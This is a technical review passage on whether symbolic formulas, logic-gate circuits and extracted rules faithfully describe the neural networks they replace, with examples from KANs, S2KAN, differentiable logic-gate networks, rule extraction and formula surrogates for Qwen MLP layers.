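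The greedy method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas, and AutoSym on FastKAN had the lowest on the other three. The smallest improvement over ordinary AutoSym was 13.6%, which was not statistically significant. AutoSym could also vary widely between seeds. On one formula, its test error over three seeds had a mean of 1,310 and a standard deviation of 2,210, compared with a mean of 0.735 and a standard deviation of 0.394 for the greedy method. In the reference configuration, the gated method failed in every run on two formulas. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed useful functions before the weights had settled.

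These errors measure how well the final formula predicts the data, not how well it matches the original KAN. The greedy method also gets much more training than AutoSym, which may account for some of the improvement. The paper acknowledges that its comparison does not equalize computing budgets.

The retraining is a more serious problem for faithfulness because it changes the network that the researcher set out to explain. The greedy method evaluates each candidate formula after the other edges have adjusted to it, and the network gets a final round of training once all the formulas are in place.

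Suppose a KAN squares a positive input on one edge and takes the square root on the next, so that its output equals its input. If the method replaces the squaring edge with x, retraining can turn the next edge into x as well. The loss returns to zero, and the extracted formula is y = x. This formula gives the correct output but omits the square and the root that the original KAN computed. AutoSym is unstable, but it would probably have found x² on the first edge because it fits the edge function itself.

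A researcher who wants to explain the original KAN could keep a copy of it, freeze all the other edges while replacing each one, and compare the node values with those in the copy. Sovrano and colleagues did not do this, and they list faithfulness "in a causal/functional sense" among the things that test error does not establish.

### Symbolic fidelity

Even if a program chooses its formulas carefully, some edge functions may not have a short one. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) measure how common this is with a score they call symbolic fidelity.

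The score excludes edges that contribute almost nothing. An edge counts as active if its output variance is more than 1% of the variance of the node it feeds and more than a hundred-millionth of the variance of the network's output.

The researcher then specifies a symbolic language. This consists of a list of basic functions, such as x, x² and sin, a maximum number J of basic functions per formula, and a tolerance ε. Each basic function g may appear as a·g(bx + c) + d, and a formula may add, multiply or nest them. An edge function φ is expressible if some formula s in the language satisfies

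√(average of (φ(x) − s(x))²) ≤ ε × (standard deviation of φ(x))

where x runs over the values that reach the edge. For an edge function that is not constant, this is the same as an R² of at least 1 − ε², which is 0.9999 for ε = 0.01 and 0.99 for ε = 0.1. Finally,

symbolic fidelity = (number of active edges that are expressible) / (number of active edges)

Bagrow and Bongard's program searches only for sums of up to three basic functions, so it can miss a short product or a nested formula.

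They illustrate the score with sin(x)/x, for x from 1 to 15. Their network applies two edge functions to one input and multiplies the results. A standard KAN learned the function accurately, but neither edge function came within ε = 0.01 of any single basic function on the list, which included sin and 1/x, so its symbolic fidelity was 0%. Their own variant, S2KAN, learned a sine on one edge and a reciprocal on the other, and scored 100%.

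Other pairs of functions fit the data as well as the readable pair, sin(x) and 1/x. For example, sin(x)·(2 + cos x) and 1/(x·(2 + cos x)) have exactly the same product. In five further runs of the standard KAN, no edge function matched a single sine or reciprocal with an R² above 0.89.

Symbolic regression on the whole standard KAN would probably return sin(x)/x with almost no error. This formula would look like an excellent explanation, but the KAN computes neither a sine nor a reciprocal. The symbolic fidelity of 0% shows that the KAN's own steps have no equally short description in the chosen language.

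The "symbolic fidelity" score measures how easily short formulas could replace a KAN's edge functions. The name can be misleading, since the score does not compare the KAN with a teacher. Bagrow and Bongard add that even a network with a perfect score can have a cumbersome overall formula, because each short formula feeds into others.

### How S2KAN chooses named functions

An edge function in S2KAN (short for softly symbolified KAN) is a sum of candidate terms:

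φ(x) = Σ zₖcₖψₖ(x) + z₀·spline(x)

Each ψₖ is a named function, such as x² or sin(2x), with its own coefficient cₖ. Each z is a gate that is 0 or 1 in the finished network. If the named functions cannot fit the data, the network can keep the spline.

As in a logic-gate network, the choices are soft during training. Each gate takes a random value from 0 to 1, and a learned number α determines which values are likely. The program draws the value from a smooth distribution, stretches its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips anything below 0 or above 1, so that gates are often exactly 0 or 1. With the paper's settings, the probability that a gate is not 0 is about

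p = 1/(1 + e^−(α + 1.6))

After training, the gate stays open if p is above ½.

The training objective balances accuracy against size:

½·log(mean squared error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets the strength of the penalty, and k is the expected number of parameters in the open terms. A named function adds 1 to k and a spline adds 15. With β = 1 and 800 examples, opening a named function is worthwhile if it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to lower it by about 12%.

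Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with a standard KAN on four sets of real measurements. The table gives their median results. The strict language allows one basic function per formula, with ε = 0.01, and the loose language allows three, with ε = 0.1.

| Quantity predicted | Test R² (KAN / S2KAN) | Strict symbolic fidelity (KAN / S2KAN) | Loose symbolic fidelity (KAN / S2KAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an airfoil | 0.911 / 0.912 | 10.5% / 22.4% | 59.6% / 91.3% |
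| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 0% / 77.8% | 83.2% / 94.4% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 0% / 35.5% | 74.5% / 92.9% |
| Critical temperature of a superconductor | 0.696 / 0.682 | 0% / 19.4% | 33.9% / 65.9% |

S2KAN was more expressible on every dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. It was also smaller. On the concrete dataset, it used 61 edge functions, compared with 448 for the standard KAN. But the scores depend heavily on the language. Changing the language alone raises the concrete KANs' score from 0% to 83.2%. S2KAN also builds its edge functions from terms that include the language's basic functions (x, x² and sin) or close relatives of them, an overlap that Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge can favor S2KAN.

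The search can also reach a good fit by adding large terms that nearly cancel each other. When Bagrow and Bongard limited the size of each term, 94.7% of the scores in their main experiments stayed the same. However, S2KAN's median score on the power-plant data, with two basic functions and ε = 0.01, fell from 64.3% to 46.4%.

### Readable networks that are wrong

A network can have high symbolic fidelity and still be inaccurate. Bagrow and Bongard also tested S2KAN on ten textbook functions with three network designs. Its median symbolic fidelity was never lower than the standard KAN's, but its median error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in only 23 of the 30 cases, compared with 29 for the standard KAN. For sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, one S2KAN design had a median R² of only 0.80, although two basic functions were enough to express every active edge in the median run.

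One of the ten functions, 2·sin(x)·cos(y), raises the same problem as additive surrogates. The design without a hidden layer can only add a function of x to a function of y. Since sin(x) and cos(y) both average zero over the range tested, its best approximation is zero. S2KAN closed every gate in all ten runs and still received a symbolic fidelity of 100%, because the definition assigns that score to any network with no active edges. Bagrow and Bongard point out that the score is a convention in this case and not a sign of success.

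Simplifying a network can also remove the behavior that a scientist wants to understand. In another experiment, the networks learned a chaotic model of plants, herbivores and carnivores. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow over time, and the leading Lyapunov exponent, which measures the rate of growth, is positive. The true exponent was 0.00814. The standard KAN's median was 0.00666, but the median for S2KAN with β = 1 was about zero, so the typical S2KAN did not reproduce the chaos. Yet S2KAN with β = 1 had higher symbolic fidelity than the standard KAN in the strict language. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, S2KAN's median exponent was 0.00664.

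Named functions can mislead a reader even when the network predicts well. In one S2KAN for concrete, the largest part of the predicted effect of age combines a linear function of log-age with two sine or cosine terms. This combination rises steadily and then levels off over the ages tested. The sine or cosine terms faithfully describe how this network computes, but they don't mean that concrete hardens in cycles.

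The formula also depends on which functions are in the library. Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from S2KAN's library and retrained it on sin(x)/x five times. In three runs, one edge was a pure sine and the other was mainly a spline that matched 1/x with an R² above 0.9999. Fitting functions from outside the library to the remaining splines can therefore uncover a missing one. In the other two runs, both edges kept splines and could not be read this simply. The missing function can also be hard to identify, since 1/x² fitted the recovered spline with an R² of about 0.998.

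### Networks with no splines left

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, remove splines entirely. Each unit forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, as an ordinary neuron does, and applies functions from a library to them. Training starts with soft mixtures of these functions and gradually sharpens them. The program then keeps one weighted sum and one function per unit and retrains the remaining constants. The finished network is already a closed-form expression, so no extraction step can introduce errors.

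A network can contain the right functions but combine them incorrectly. One of the targets was sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x). The Symbolic-KAN predicted it with a relative error of 0.8%, and its units included the target's component functions, sin, cos and 1/(1 + u²). But its last layer adds a cosine to a 1/(1 + u²), and the inputs to both come from sines of mixtures of x² and another sine. The target has no nested sines, and it multiplies 1/(1 + x²) by a sine instead of adding it to a cosine.

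The functions also changed with the range of the data. Faroughi and colleagues trained networks to solve a reaction-diffusion equation whose solution is sin³(6x). For x from −2 to 2, the six first-layer units used a cosine, two exponentials and three squares. For x from −4 to 4, they used three sines, a cosine and two copies of x. Relative errors were about 0.06% and 0.9%, respectively. Faroughi and colleagues see the shift toward sines as evidence that the method gradually uncovers the correct form. But the solution was the same on both ranges, so the exponentials and squares more likely appeared because they were sufficient to fit it on the shorter one.

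Both networks were also much larger than necessary, although Faroughi and colleagues had turned off the optional step that removes unnecessary units. Each network had 24 sine units, but two would have been enough, since sin³(6x) = (3·sin(6x) − sin(18x))/4. Each formula accurately describes its network, but neither shows the simple structure of the solution.

### Smoothing the teacher

Another way to make formulas fit better is to change the teacher. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that symbolic distillation often fails because ordinary MLPs learn irregular functions with steep slopes, which short formulas cannot follow. They therefore train the MLP to minimize

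mean squared error + λ × (average squared slope at the training points)

where the slope is the length of the vector of the output's derivatives with respect to the inputs. A larger λ gives a smoother teacher. They also try a penalty on the weight matrices that limits slopes everywhere, including far from the data. In both cases, they then fit a formula to the teacher's outputs by symbolic regression.

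The experiments covered 20 datasets, with 50 trials on each. Compared with formulas from ordinary teachers, the slope penalty raised the formulas' R² on test data by an average of 0.053, and the weight penalty by 0.036. The gains varied greatly. The slope penalty raised R² from 0.11 to 0.33 on a dataset of football players, but only from 0.909 to 0.911 on power-plant data.

Smoothing made the teachers less accurate. On California house prices, an ordinary teacher had an R² of 0.771 and an average slope of 34.9. With λ = 0.1, the slope fell to 0.71 and the R² to 0.628. With λ = 1, the R² was 0.425, about the same as the 0.427 from symbolic regression on the data without a teacher. The weakest penalty that Dhar and colleagues tabulate removed almost a fifth of the teacher's R² on house prices, although they call the loss of accuracy small and controlled. Their main experiment also tried weaker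 penalties.

Olah's Jacobian matching changes the surrogate so that its slopes match the teacher's. This procedure does roughly the reverse, changing the teacher so that a simple surrogate can match it. Some of the teacher's steep slopes may be noise, which can be removed without harm. Others may come from a real rule, such as a sudden jump in the output when an input crosses a threshold. A slope penalty discourages such jumps if training points lie near them. The resulting formula could closely match the smoothed teacher but omit a rule that the ordinary teacher followed.

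### Explaining a network or replacing it

An obvious objection to S2KAN, Symbolic-KAN and smoothed teachers is that they produce a new, readable network instead of explaining the original one.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) build classifiers that first predict concepts people understand, such as "round" or "red", and then combine them into an answer. To find formulas for the second step, they train small MLPs as placeholders, run symbolic regression, replace the MLPs with the formulas, and retrain the formulas' constants together with the rest of the system. Users can choose which operations the formulas may contain, so two users may get different formulas from the same placeholder. This is sensible if the formula is a tool for the user, but at most one of the two formulas could describe the placeholder's steps.

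The reply to the objection is that a readable network is the better goal. Dhar and colleagues call their formula "not an explanation, but the model *itself*". If a hospital or an engineer uses the formula to make predictions, there is no separate predictor for it to misrepresent, so there would be no need to test its faithfulness to an MLP that nobody uses.

This reply is convincing when the readable network predicts about as well as the original. On the power-plant data, S2KAN was slightly more accurate than the standard KAN, and the typical run had no splines left. But on airfoil noise, the formulas that Dhar and colleagues distilled from smoothed teachers had an average R² of 0.39, compared with 0.912 for S2KAN on the same NASA measurements. Although the experiments split the data differently and the formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the gap is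 too large to justify replacing an accurate network with the formula.

Researchers have also tested readable replacements only on easy problems so far. The largest of Bagrow and Bongard's networks takes 13 inputs, five of which they calculated from the other eight using knowledge of how concrete behaves. A reader still has to combine 61 short formulas to follow one of its predictions.

The reply also fails if the question is about a particular existing network. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model made a harmful decision, or whether it contains a hidden rule, can't find out from a different model trained on the same data. The new model may lack the rule because training found another solution or because the complexity penalty removed it.

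Readable networks might also serve this purpose. A researcher could train an S2KAN on an existing MLP's recorded outputs, propose which of the S2KAN's nodes correspond to which of the MLP's internal values, and train the S2KAN to match the results of interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues' example with AND shows that such training can make a network's steps match a formula's. Here, though, the MLP would have to stay fixed, and only the S2KAN could change.

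## Logic-gate networks as surrogates

The standard method for building a logic-gate network uses gradient descent to train a network of soft mixtures of Boolean gates. A program then replaces each mixture with the gate that has the largest share in it, which produces the circuit that people read. The soft network is therefore a teacher and the circuit is its surrogate, even if no other network is involved.

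### One soft gate

Each node stores 16 trainable numbers z₁, …, z₁₆, one for each two-input gate. A softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A lower temperature τ gives more of the total weight to the gate with the largest number. The node's soft output is Σ πᵢgᵢ(a, b), where πᵢ is the weight of gate i and gᵢ is the gate's real-valued version. Brändle and colleagues list all 16 versions. In a classifier, the last layer has a group of nodes for each class, and the network picks the class whose group has the highest total.

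Suppose a node ends training with shares of 0.40 for AND, 0.35 for XOR and 0.25 for OR. Its soft output is 0.40·ab + 0.35·(a + b − 2ab) + 0.25·(a + b − ab), which simplifies to 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.55ab.

| Inputs (a, b) | Soft output | Output of the kept gate, AND |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.65 | 1 |

Rounding the soft outputs to 0 or 1 gives the truth table of OR, the gate with the smallest share of the three. The circuit gets an AND instead because AND has the largest single share, even though XOR and OR both return 1 for (0, 1) and together outweigh it.

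Two nodes that compute the same soft function during training can become different gates in the finished circuit. A node with shares of 0.60 for OR, 0.35 for the gate that always returns 0, and 0.05 for AND also outputs 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.55ab for every a and b, but the program would keep OR there.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) traces discretization errors to the parametrization of the gates in these networks, and proposes one a quarter of the size. A two-input node needs only four numbers, because its outputs on the four binary input pairs determine its soft output for all other inputs. Rounding those four numbers would give OR for both of our nodes.

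### Half the gates undecided

The discretization gap usually compares only the accuracies of a soft network and its circuit. If both are 90% accurate but never err on the same input, the gap is zero even though their answers differ on 20% of inputs.

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied the discretization gap on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. Their standard network had 12 layers of about 256,000 nodes. They report that discretization can reduce the accuracy of such networks by about 3%, and that deeper networks had larger gaps.

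They also looked at how evenly each node divided its shares. In a network trained in the ordinary way, 49.81% of the nodes divided them about as evenly after training as freshly initialized nodes do. In the extreme case where all 16 shares are equal, the node passes on no information. It outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, because the gates form pairs, such as AND and NAND, whose outputs add up to 1. When the shares are nearly equal, the program still replaces the node with a single gate, the one with the largest share.

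If training has barely changed a node, its label depends largely on its random starting numbers. A reader who tried to explain the purpose of an XOR there would be interpreting noise. Anyone interpreting a circuit should therefore keep the shares as well as the gates, and be suspicious of any gate that won narrowly. The damage also depends on which gate wins. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, count the truth-table rows on which two gates differ. XOR differs from OR on one of the four rows and from AND on three.

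### Selecting a gate and computing with it

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, splits the gap in two by measuring accuracy at an intermediate stage. At that stage each node has kept a single gate but still uses its real-valued formula. With A for accuracy,

A(mixtures) − A(circuit) = [A(mixtures) − A(single soft gates)] + [A(single soft gates) − A(circuit)]

The first bracket is the selection gap, and the second is the computation gap.

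The same split applies to the output of one node. If our node with the AND label receives 0.6 and 0.7, its mixture outputs 0.549, while the real-valued AND outputs 0.42. A circuit needs binary inputs, which Brändle and colleagues get from MNIST images by rounding at 0.5. Rounding turns 0.6 and 0.7 into ones, so the Boolean AND outputs 1. Selecting the gate therefore lowers the output by 0.129, and computing with bits then raises it by 0.58. When the network's inputs are binary from the start, the computation gap is zero, because the real-valued formulas agree with the truth tables on 0 and 1.

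Kim attributes the selection gap to hedging. A mixture can output 0.6 for binary inputs, which no single gate can do, and training may find that a blend lowers the loss even though none of the gates in it would work well alone. Kim proves that the selection gap at a node is at most

(1 − share of the kept gate) × (largest difference between the kept gate and any other)

For our node the limit is 0.6 on binary inputs, and the input (0, 1) reaches it.

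Yousefi and colleagues reduce hedging by using only one gate per node at a time during training. They add Gumbel noise to each zᵢ, which is a random number −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The node then uses the gate with the highest total. With τ = 1 in the softmax, this selects each gate with a probability equal to its share, so our node would act as an AND 40% of the time, an XOR 35% and an OR 25%. A sudden switch between gates has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the program computes the slope as if the node had output a soft mixture. On CIFAR-10, this method cut the discretization gap by 98% and left no undecided nodes.

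The explanation is disputed. Yousefi and colleagues argue that the noise favors solutions where small changes to the shares matter little, so discretization does less harm. Kim attributes the benefit to using a single gate in training, and tested this and the noise separately on black-and-white MNIST digits. The figures are the peak selection gaps.

| | No noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24% | 40% |
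| Single gate | 0% | 1% |

Noise made the mixtures worse, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. However, the comparison used a temperature of 2, where Yousefi and colleagues' theory predicts almost no smoothing, so it does not test that theory decisively. It does show that the gap can be closed without noise. The 0% figure is true by construction, because a node that always uses its most likely gate in training uses the same gate in the circuit.

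This is the best available remedy for the faithfulness problem. With binary inputs, the circuit is the same network whose errors were used in training, so there is no separate soft network for it to misrepresent. The slopes are still approximate, which affects how well the network learns but not whether the circuit describes it. Kim's version, which also adjusts the temperature used for the slopes, reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST and over 58% on CIFAR-10.

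### Confident gates in a poor circuit

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that the most likely gate is not always a safe choice, even when its share is much larger than the others. The proof uses a construction simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a network has to predict an outcome that is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is 0.64. The network has 100 nodes and outputs 0.64 times the sum of their outputs. Each node puts 99% of its weight on the gate that always returns 0 and 1% on the gate that always returns 1. The node outputs add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the soft network predicts the optimal 0.64. If each node keeps only its highest-weighted gate, every node outputs 0, so the resulting circuit predicts 0 and its average squared error is higher by 0.64² = 0.4096. The increase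 would be the same with 10,000 nodes that each put 99.99% of their weight on the gate that always returns 0.

Each node's output changes by only 0.01, but all the changes go in the same direction. Checking the surrogate one gate at a time would show almost perfect agreement and miss this.

A much better circuit exists, with one constant 1 and 99 constant 0s. The discrete optimality gap is Gerlach's term for the difference in loss between the circuit one gets and the best possible one. It is separate from the discretization gap, since a circuit can perform as well as its soft network while a better circuit exists. In this example, the best circuit also reproduces the soft network's prediction. In general, a reader who wants to understand the soft network needs the circuit closest to it, which may have to reproduce the network's mistakes.

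Finding better gates was difficult in practice. Gerlach used slopes to estimate how fixing a node to one gate would change the loss of an image classifier. For the most likely gate, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.99 with the measured change, depending on the layer and network. The evenness of the shares predicted the change much less well, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.45. But choosing the gate with the best estimate was unreliable, because the estimates hold only for small changes in a node's output. Some of these choices appeared to beat the most likely gate, but the advantage disappeared on separate data.

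### Distilling an ordinary network into gates

A logic-gate network can also learn from an ordinary neural network. Suh and Jha trained MLPs on 20 public tabular datasets, such as medical records, and used each MLP as the teacher for a logic-gate network. The student's design comes from *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024). Its first layer turns measurements into bits by comparing them with learned thresholds, and its last layer counts how many active gates support each class. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the wiring, with the other held fixed.

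The student minimizes

α·T²·KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + (1 − α)·CE(student, label)

The KL term is the divergence between the teacher's and student's class probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is −log of the student's probability for the correct label. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The distillation temperature T evens out both sets of probabilities in the KL term. For example, if the teacher's raw scores for two classes are 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 73% and 27% at T = 4. This lets the student learn more about the classes to which the teacher assigns low probability. The factor T² keeps the KL term's gradients on the same scale as the cross-entropy term's.

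Suh and Jha tried four variants, which differ in how they set α and T and in whether the teacher guides the choice of gates, wiring or both. The table gives class-averaged test accuracy for some of the 20 datasets.

| Dataset | MLP teacher | Logic network trained without a teacher | Best distilled logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| EyeMovements | 56.7% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
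| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| PDAC | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The largest gain was over 15 points, on Liver. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the last column shows the best of four variants, chosen by test accuracy. The variant that produced this gain raised accuracy on 11 of the datasets and lowered it on the other nine.

The results on EyeMovements and Heart are the best in the table if the goal is an accurate circuit, but they are poor if the goal is to explain the MLP, because the difference in accuracy between student and teacher sets a minimum for how often they disagree. With each class counted equally, they disagree on at least 2.8% of the Heart cases and at least 27% of the PDAC cases. The true rates could be much higher, because cases that only the student gets right offset cases that only the teacher gets right in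 the accuracy figures.

The loss function encourages these disagreements, because its label term pushes the student away from the teacher's answer wherever the teacher is wrong about a training case. Suh and Jha acknowledge that distillation does not simply transfer the teacher's decision function, and suggest that the softened probabilities work as a better training signal. A student may also find good rules without a teacher. On a kidney disease dataset, the logic network trained that way scored 100%, and the MLP scored 99%.

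Suh and Jha report accuracy, circuit size and training time, but not how often a student gives the same answer as its teacher. They could have measured this without new training by comparing predictions they already had. Without that measurement, their results give no evidence that any of the circuits describes an MLP, even at the level of outputs.

Suh and Jha trace a student's decision that a patient has hepatitis C through the gates to thresholds on three blood measurements, including an alkaline phosphatase level above about 40.6. The "disease" class won by eight votes to seven. The trace is an accurate and readable account of the student's decision, but a reader could easily mistake it for an account of the MLP's. The student's accuracy was 93.6% and the MLP's was 98.1%, and nothing shows that the MLP uses these thresholds or reaches the same diagnosis for this patient. Suh and Jha suggest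 that future students could also match the teacher's intermediate stages, which would at least allow some steps in the two models to be compared.

### Translating one neuron at a time

Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020), in *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, kept much closer to the teacher's structure. They trained small ReLU networks on medical records and rounded every neuron's output to a fixed number of bits. They then fitted a random forest (a handful of decision trees that vote) for each neuron to predict its bits from the previous layer's bits. Decision trees are easy to write as ANDs and NOTs, so they converted each forest into a block of gates. They connected the blocks in the same way as the neurons and ran a program to remove redundant gates.

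Before that last step, every neuron has its own block, so a researcher could set a neuron and its block to the same value and compare the effects. Suh and Jha's student networks lack this correspondence. But the blocks are fitted to data, unlike the exact compilations of binary neurons by Shi and colleagues, so a block may be wrong on input combinations missing from the data. Errors can also build up, because each forest learns from the teacher's own values but receives the outputs of other forests in the finished circuit.

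The results were uneven. For a network that predicts which patients with gastrointestinal bleeding need hospital treatment, the circuit matched the network's accuracy of 83.28% exactly. For a network that predicts the survival of veterans with HIV, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 37.7% with six-bit values and 39.4% with 32-bit values. Guessing would give 33.3%. At either precision, the circuit must disagree with the network on more than a third of the cases. A circuit built from the same parts as a network therefore does not necessarily behave like it.

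Brudermueller and colleagues also chose forests for better generalization, which has little to do with faithfulness. They expected the trees to ignore inputs that don't matter in the training data. Their other method built the network's multiplications and additions out of gates, following the rounded network's arithmetic step by step. With 18-bit values, this circuit matched the forests' 83.28% accuracy on the bleeding data. With seven bits, its accuracy fell to 70.36% while the forests' stayed at 83.28%, so the forests must have departed from the rounded arithmetic. As with Suh and Jha, the paper reports accuracies and circuit sizes, but no rate of agreement with the teacher, either for whole networks or for single neurons.

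### Rules with a measured fidelity

Research on rule extraction does better, since it commonly reports fidelity, the agreement rate between the rules and the network. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a method that turns a network into if-then rules. Each neuron in the network applies a learned polynomial curve to its weighted sum, and the curve's turning points and bends help divide the range of that sum into intervals. Each condition in a rule requires one first-layer neuron's sum to lie within a particular interval. A rule combines a few such conditions and names a class, and a small decision tree handles inputs that match no rule.

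They compared Bern2Edge with three older methods, DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE, at telling gamma rays from background in telescope data. The two Bern2Edge rows differ in how strongly the program avoids overlapping rules.

| Method | Average number of rules | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| REM-D | 3,617 | 78.6% | 89.4% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
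| Bern2Edge, weak penalty on overlap | 44 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, strong penalty on overlap | 24 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

The smallest set of rules is the most faithful of the five, but it is less accurate than two of the others. Anyone who had only the accuracies, as readers of Suh and Jha do, would have picked ECLAIRE. Similarly, in an experiment on census data, the decision tree agreed with the network on 87.7% of the inputs that no rule covered, but was slightly more accurate than the network on them, at 72.1% against 71.9%.

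Fidelity also needs a baseline, because in a two-class task any two models that are each right 84% of the time must agree on at least 68% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. A fairer baseline would be the agreement between the network and rules learned directly from the labels, which Gamal El-Din and colleagues do not report.

The rules' fidelity of 94.6% also does not mean that they follow the network's steps. Unlike most surrogates, the rules refer to real neurons in their conditions. But for this dataset the program keeps only the three largest weights in each sum, and the rules go directly from the first layer to the answer, skipping the later layers' computations.

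Fidelity also depends on which network the rules are compared with. In both Bern2Edge rows of the table, Gamal El-Din and colleagues took the rules from a student they had distilled from an ordinary ReLU network. They describe fidelity as agreement with the "underlying network", which appears to be the student. The older methods extracted their rules directly from ReLU networks, so the figures are not directly comparable. For example, if the student agreed with its own teacher on 95% of inputs, the rules with a fidelity of 94.6% could agree with that teacher on anywhere from 89.6% to 99.6% of inputs.

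## Formulas for parts of language models

Symbolic regression works best on functions with a few inputs, but the parts of a language model have hundreds or thousands. Each MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, takes a vector of 1,536 numbers, expands it to 8,960 and returns another 1,536. No search can cover the possible formulas in that many variables. Researchers have tried compressing the vectors before the search, deriving simpler formulas directly from the weights, and building language models out of one-input functions that are easy to fit.

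### Eight formulas in place of a layer

Tan and colleagues ran about 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through Qwen and recorded each MLP's input and output vectors. They compressed these vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They represented each input by its coordinates along 32 directions and each output by its coordinates along eight. They then used PySR on 6,000 sampled tokens to search for eight formulas, one for each output coordinate, using only addition, multiplication, 1/x, sin and exp.

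To run the surrogate, a program projects the MLP's input onto the 32 directions, evaluates the eight formulas, and expands the results into a vector of 1,536 numbers. This output can vary along only eight directions, whatever the formulas are.

Tan and colleagues tried this on each of Qwen's 28 layers separately and ranked the layers by how much the perplexity rose. They then replaced several layers at once, starting with those that raised it least, without retraining the rest of the network. The original perplexity was 10.79. The table shows the rise for the formulas and for two controls. In the compression control, the original MLP still runs, but with its inputs compressed to the same 32 directions and its outputs to the same eight. The skip control removes the MLP.

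| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

The method can replace up to four layers without raising perplexity by more than 3 points. With four replaced, Qwen ran 9.8% faster and needed 10.7% less memory, and no other model in the comparison was both faster and lower in perplexity. Replacing a fifth layer raised perplexity to 14.21, the same as that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is 14% faster. The formulas therefore have some practical use, but only within a narrow range.

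The choice of layers mattered a good deal. In an earlier version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced layers 7, 14 and 21, simply because they were evenly spaced, and perplexity rose by 3.14. Replacing the three layers that were least harmful to replace raised it by only 1.65. However, Tan and colleagues appear to have ranked the layers on the same text they used for the final scores, which makes the scores look slightly better than they would on new text.

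With the skip control as the baseline and perplexities converted to losses, loss recovery is 21% for one layer and 30% for four. The formulas therefore fail to reproduce most of what these layers contribute to prediction.

Even these percentages may overstate how much the formulas contribute. PCA subtracts the average output before compressing and normally adds it back when expanding the result, so the surrogate would return the layer's average output even if all eight formulas were zero. That may well be better than returning nothing. A control that always returned this average would show how much of the 21% comes from the formulas. The skip control is also slightly unclear, because the paper describes it as replacing the MLP with an identity function. Taken literally, this adds the MLP's input to the model's running vector instead of adding nothing, which could do more damage than removing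 the MLP.

### Do the formulas copy the compressed layer?

Tan and colleagues say that the formulas and compression alone reduce quality by nearly the same amount at most points, and conclude that compression causes most of the loss. Their figures support this for up to three layers, where the two reductions differ by no more than 0.031. From four layers on, the formulas do clearly better than compression alone. With seven layers, compressing the original MLPs' inputs and outputs reduces quality more than skipping the MLPs does.

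A formula that copied the compressed MLP exactly would reduce the language model's performance by the same amount. Formulas that reduce it less must be computing something else. The original MLP never receives compressed inputs in normal use and may respond badly to them, while a short formula may respond more mildly. This would make the formulas better replacements for the MLP but less accurate descriptions of what it computes.

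The formulas degrade the model less than compression alone does in 14 of the 28 layers. Most of the differences are tiny, but in layer 13 the degradation is 0.455 with the formulas and 0.666 with compression alone. Layer 13 is fourth in the ranking, and the gap in the table appears when it is added to the first three. Tan and colleagues ranked the layers by the formulas' results, so a layer ranks higher if its formulas happen to do well. This biases the comparison with compression somewhat in the formulas' favor.

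In layer 1, the formulas raised perplexity by 1,981.7, while compression alone raised it by 4.8, possibly because 1/x and exp can return enormous values on inputs that differ only slightly from the 6,000 samples, and these values then reach every later layer. The same procedure produced the formulas for layer 15, which did the least harm, so each layer needs its own replacement test.

The test does not show whether the formulas compute the output the same way the MLP does. The original MLP has 8,960 intermediate values between its input and output, and none has been matched to a term in the formulas. PCA selects directions by variance, so later layers might not use the eight output directions separately.

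### Would a linear map do as well?

The experiment also lacks a linear control. A linear map from 32 inputs to eight outputs has only 264 constants and is quick to fit. If this map raised the perplexity no more than the formulas did, a reader could learn nothing about the layer from the formulas' sines and reciprocals.

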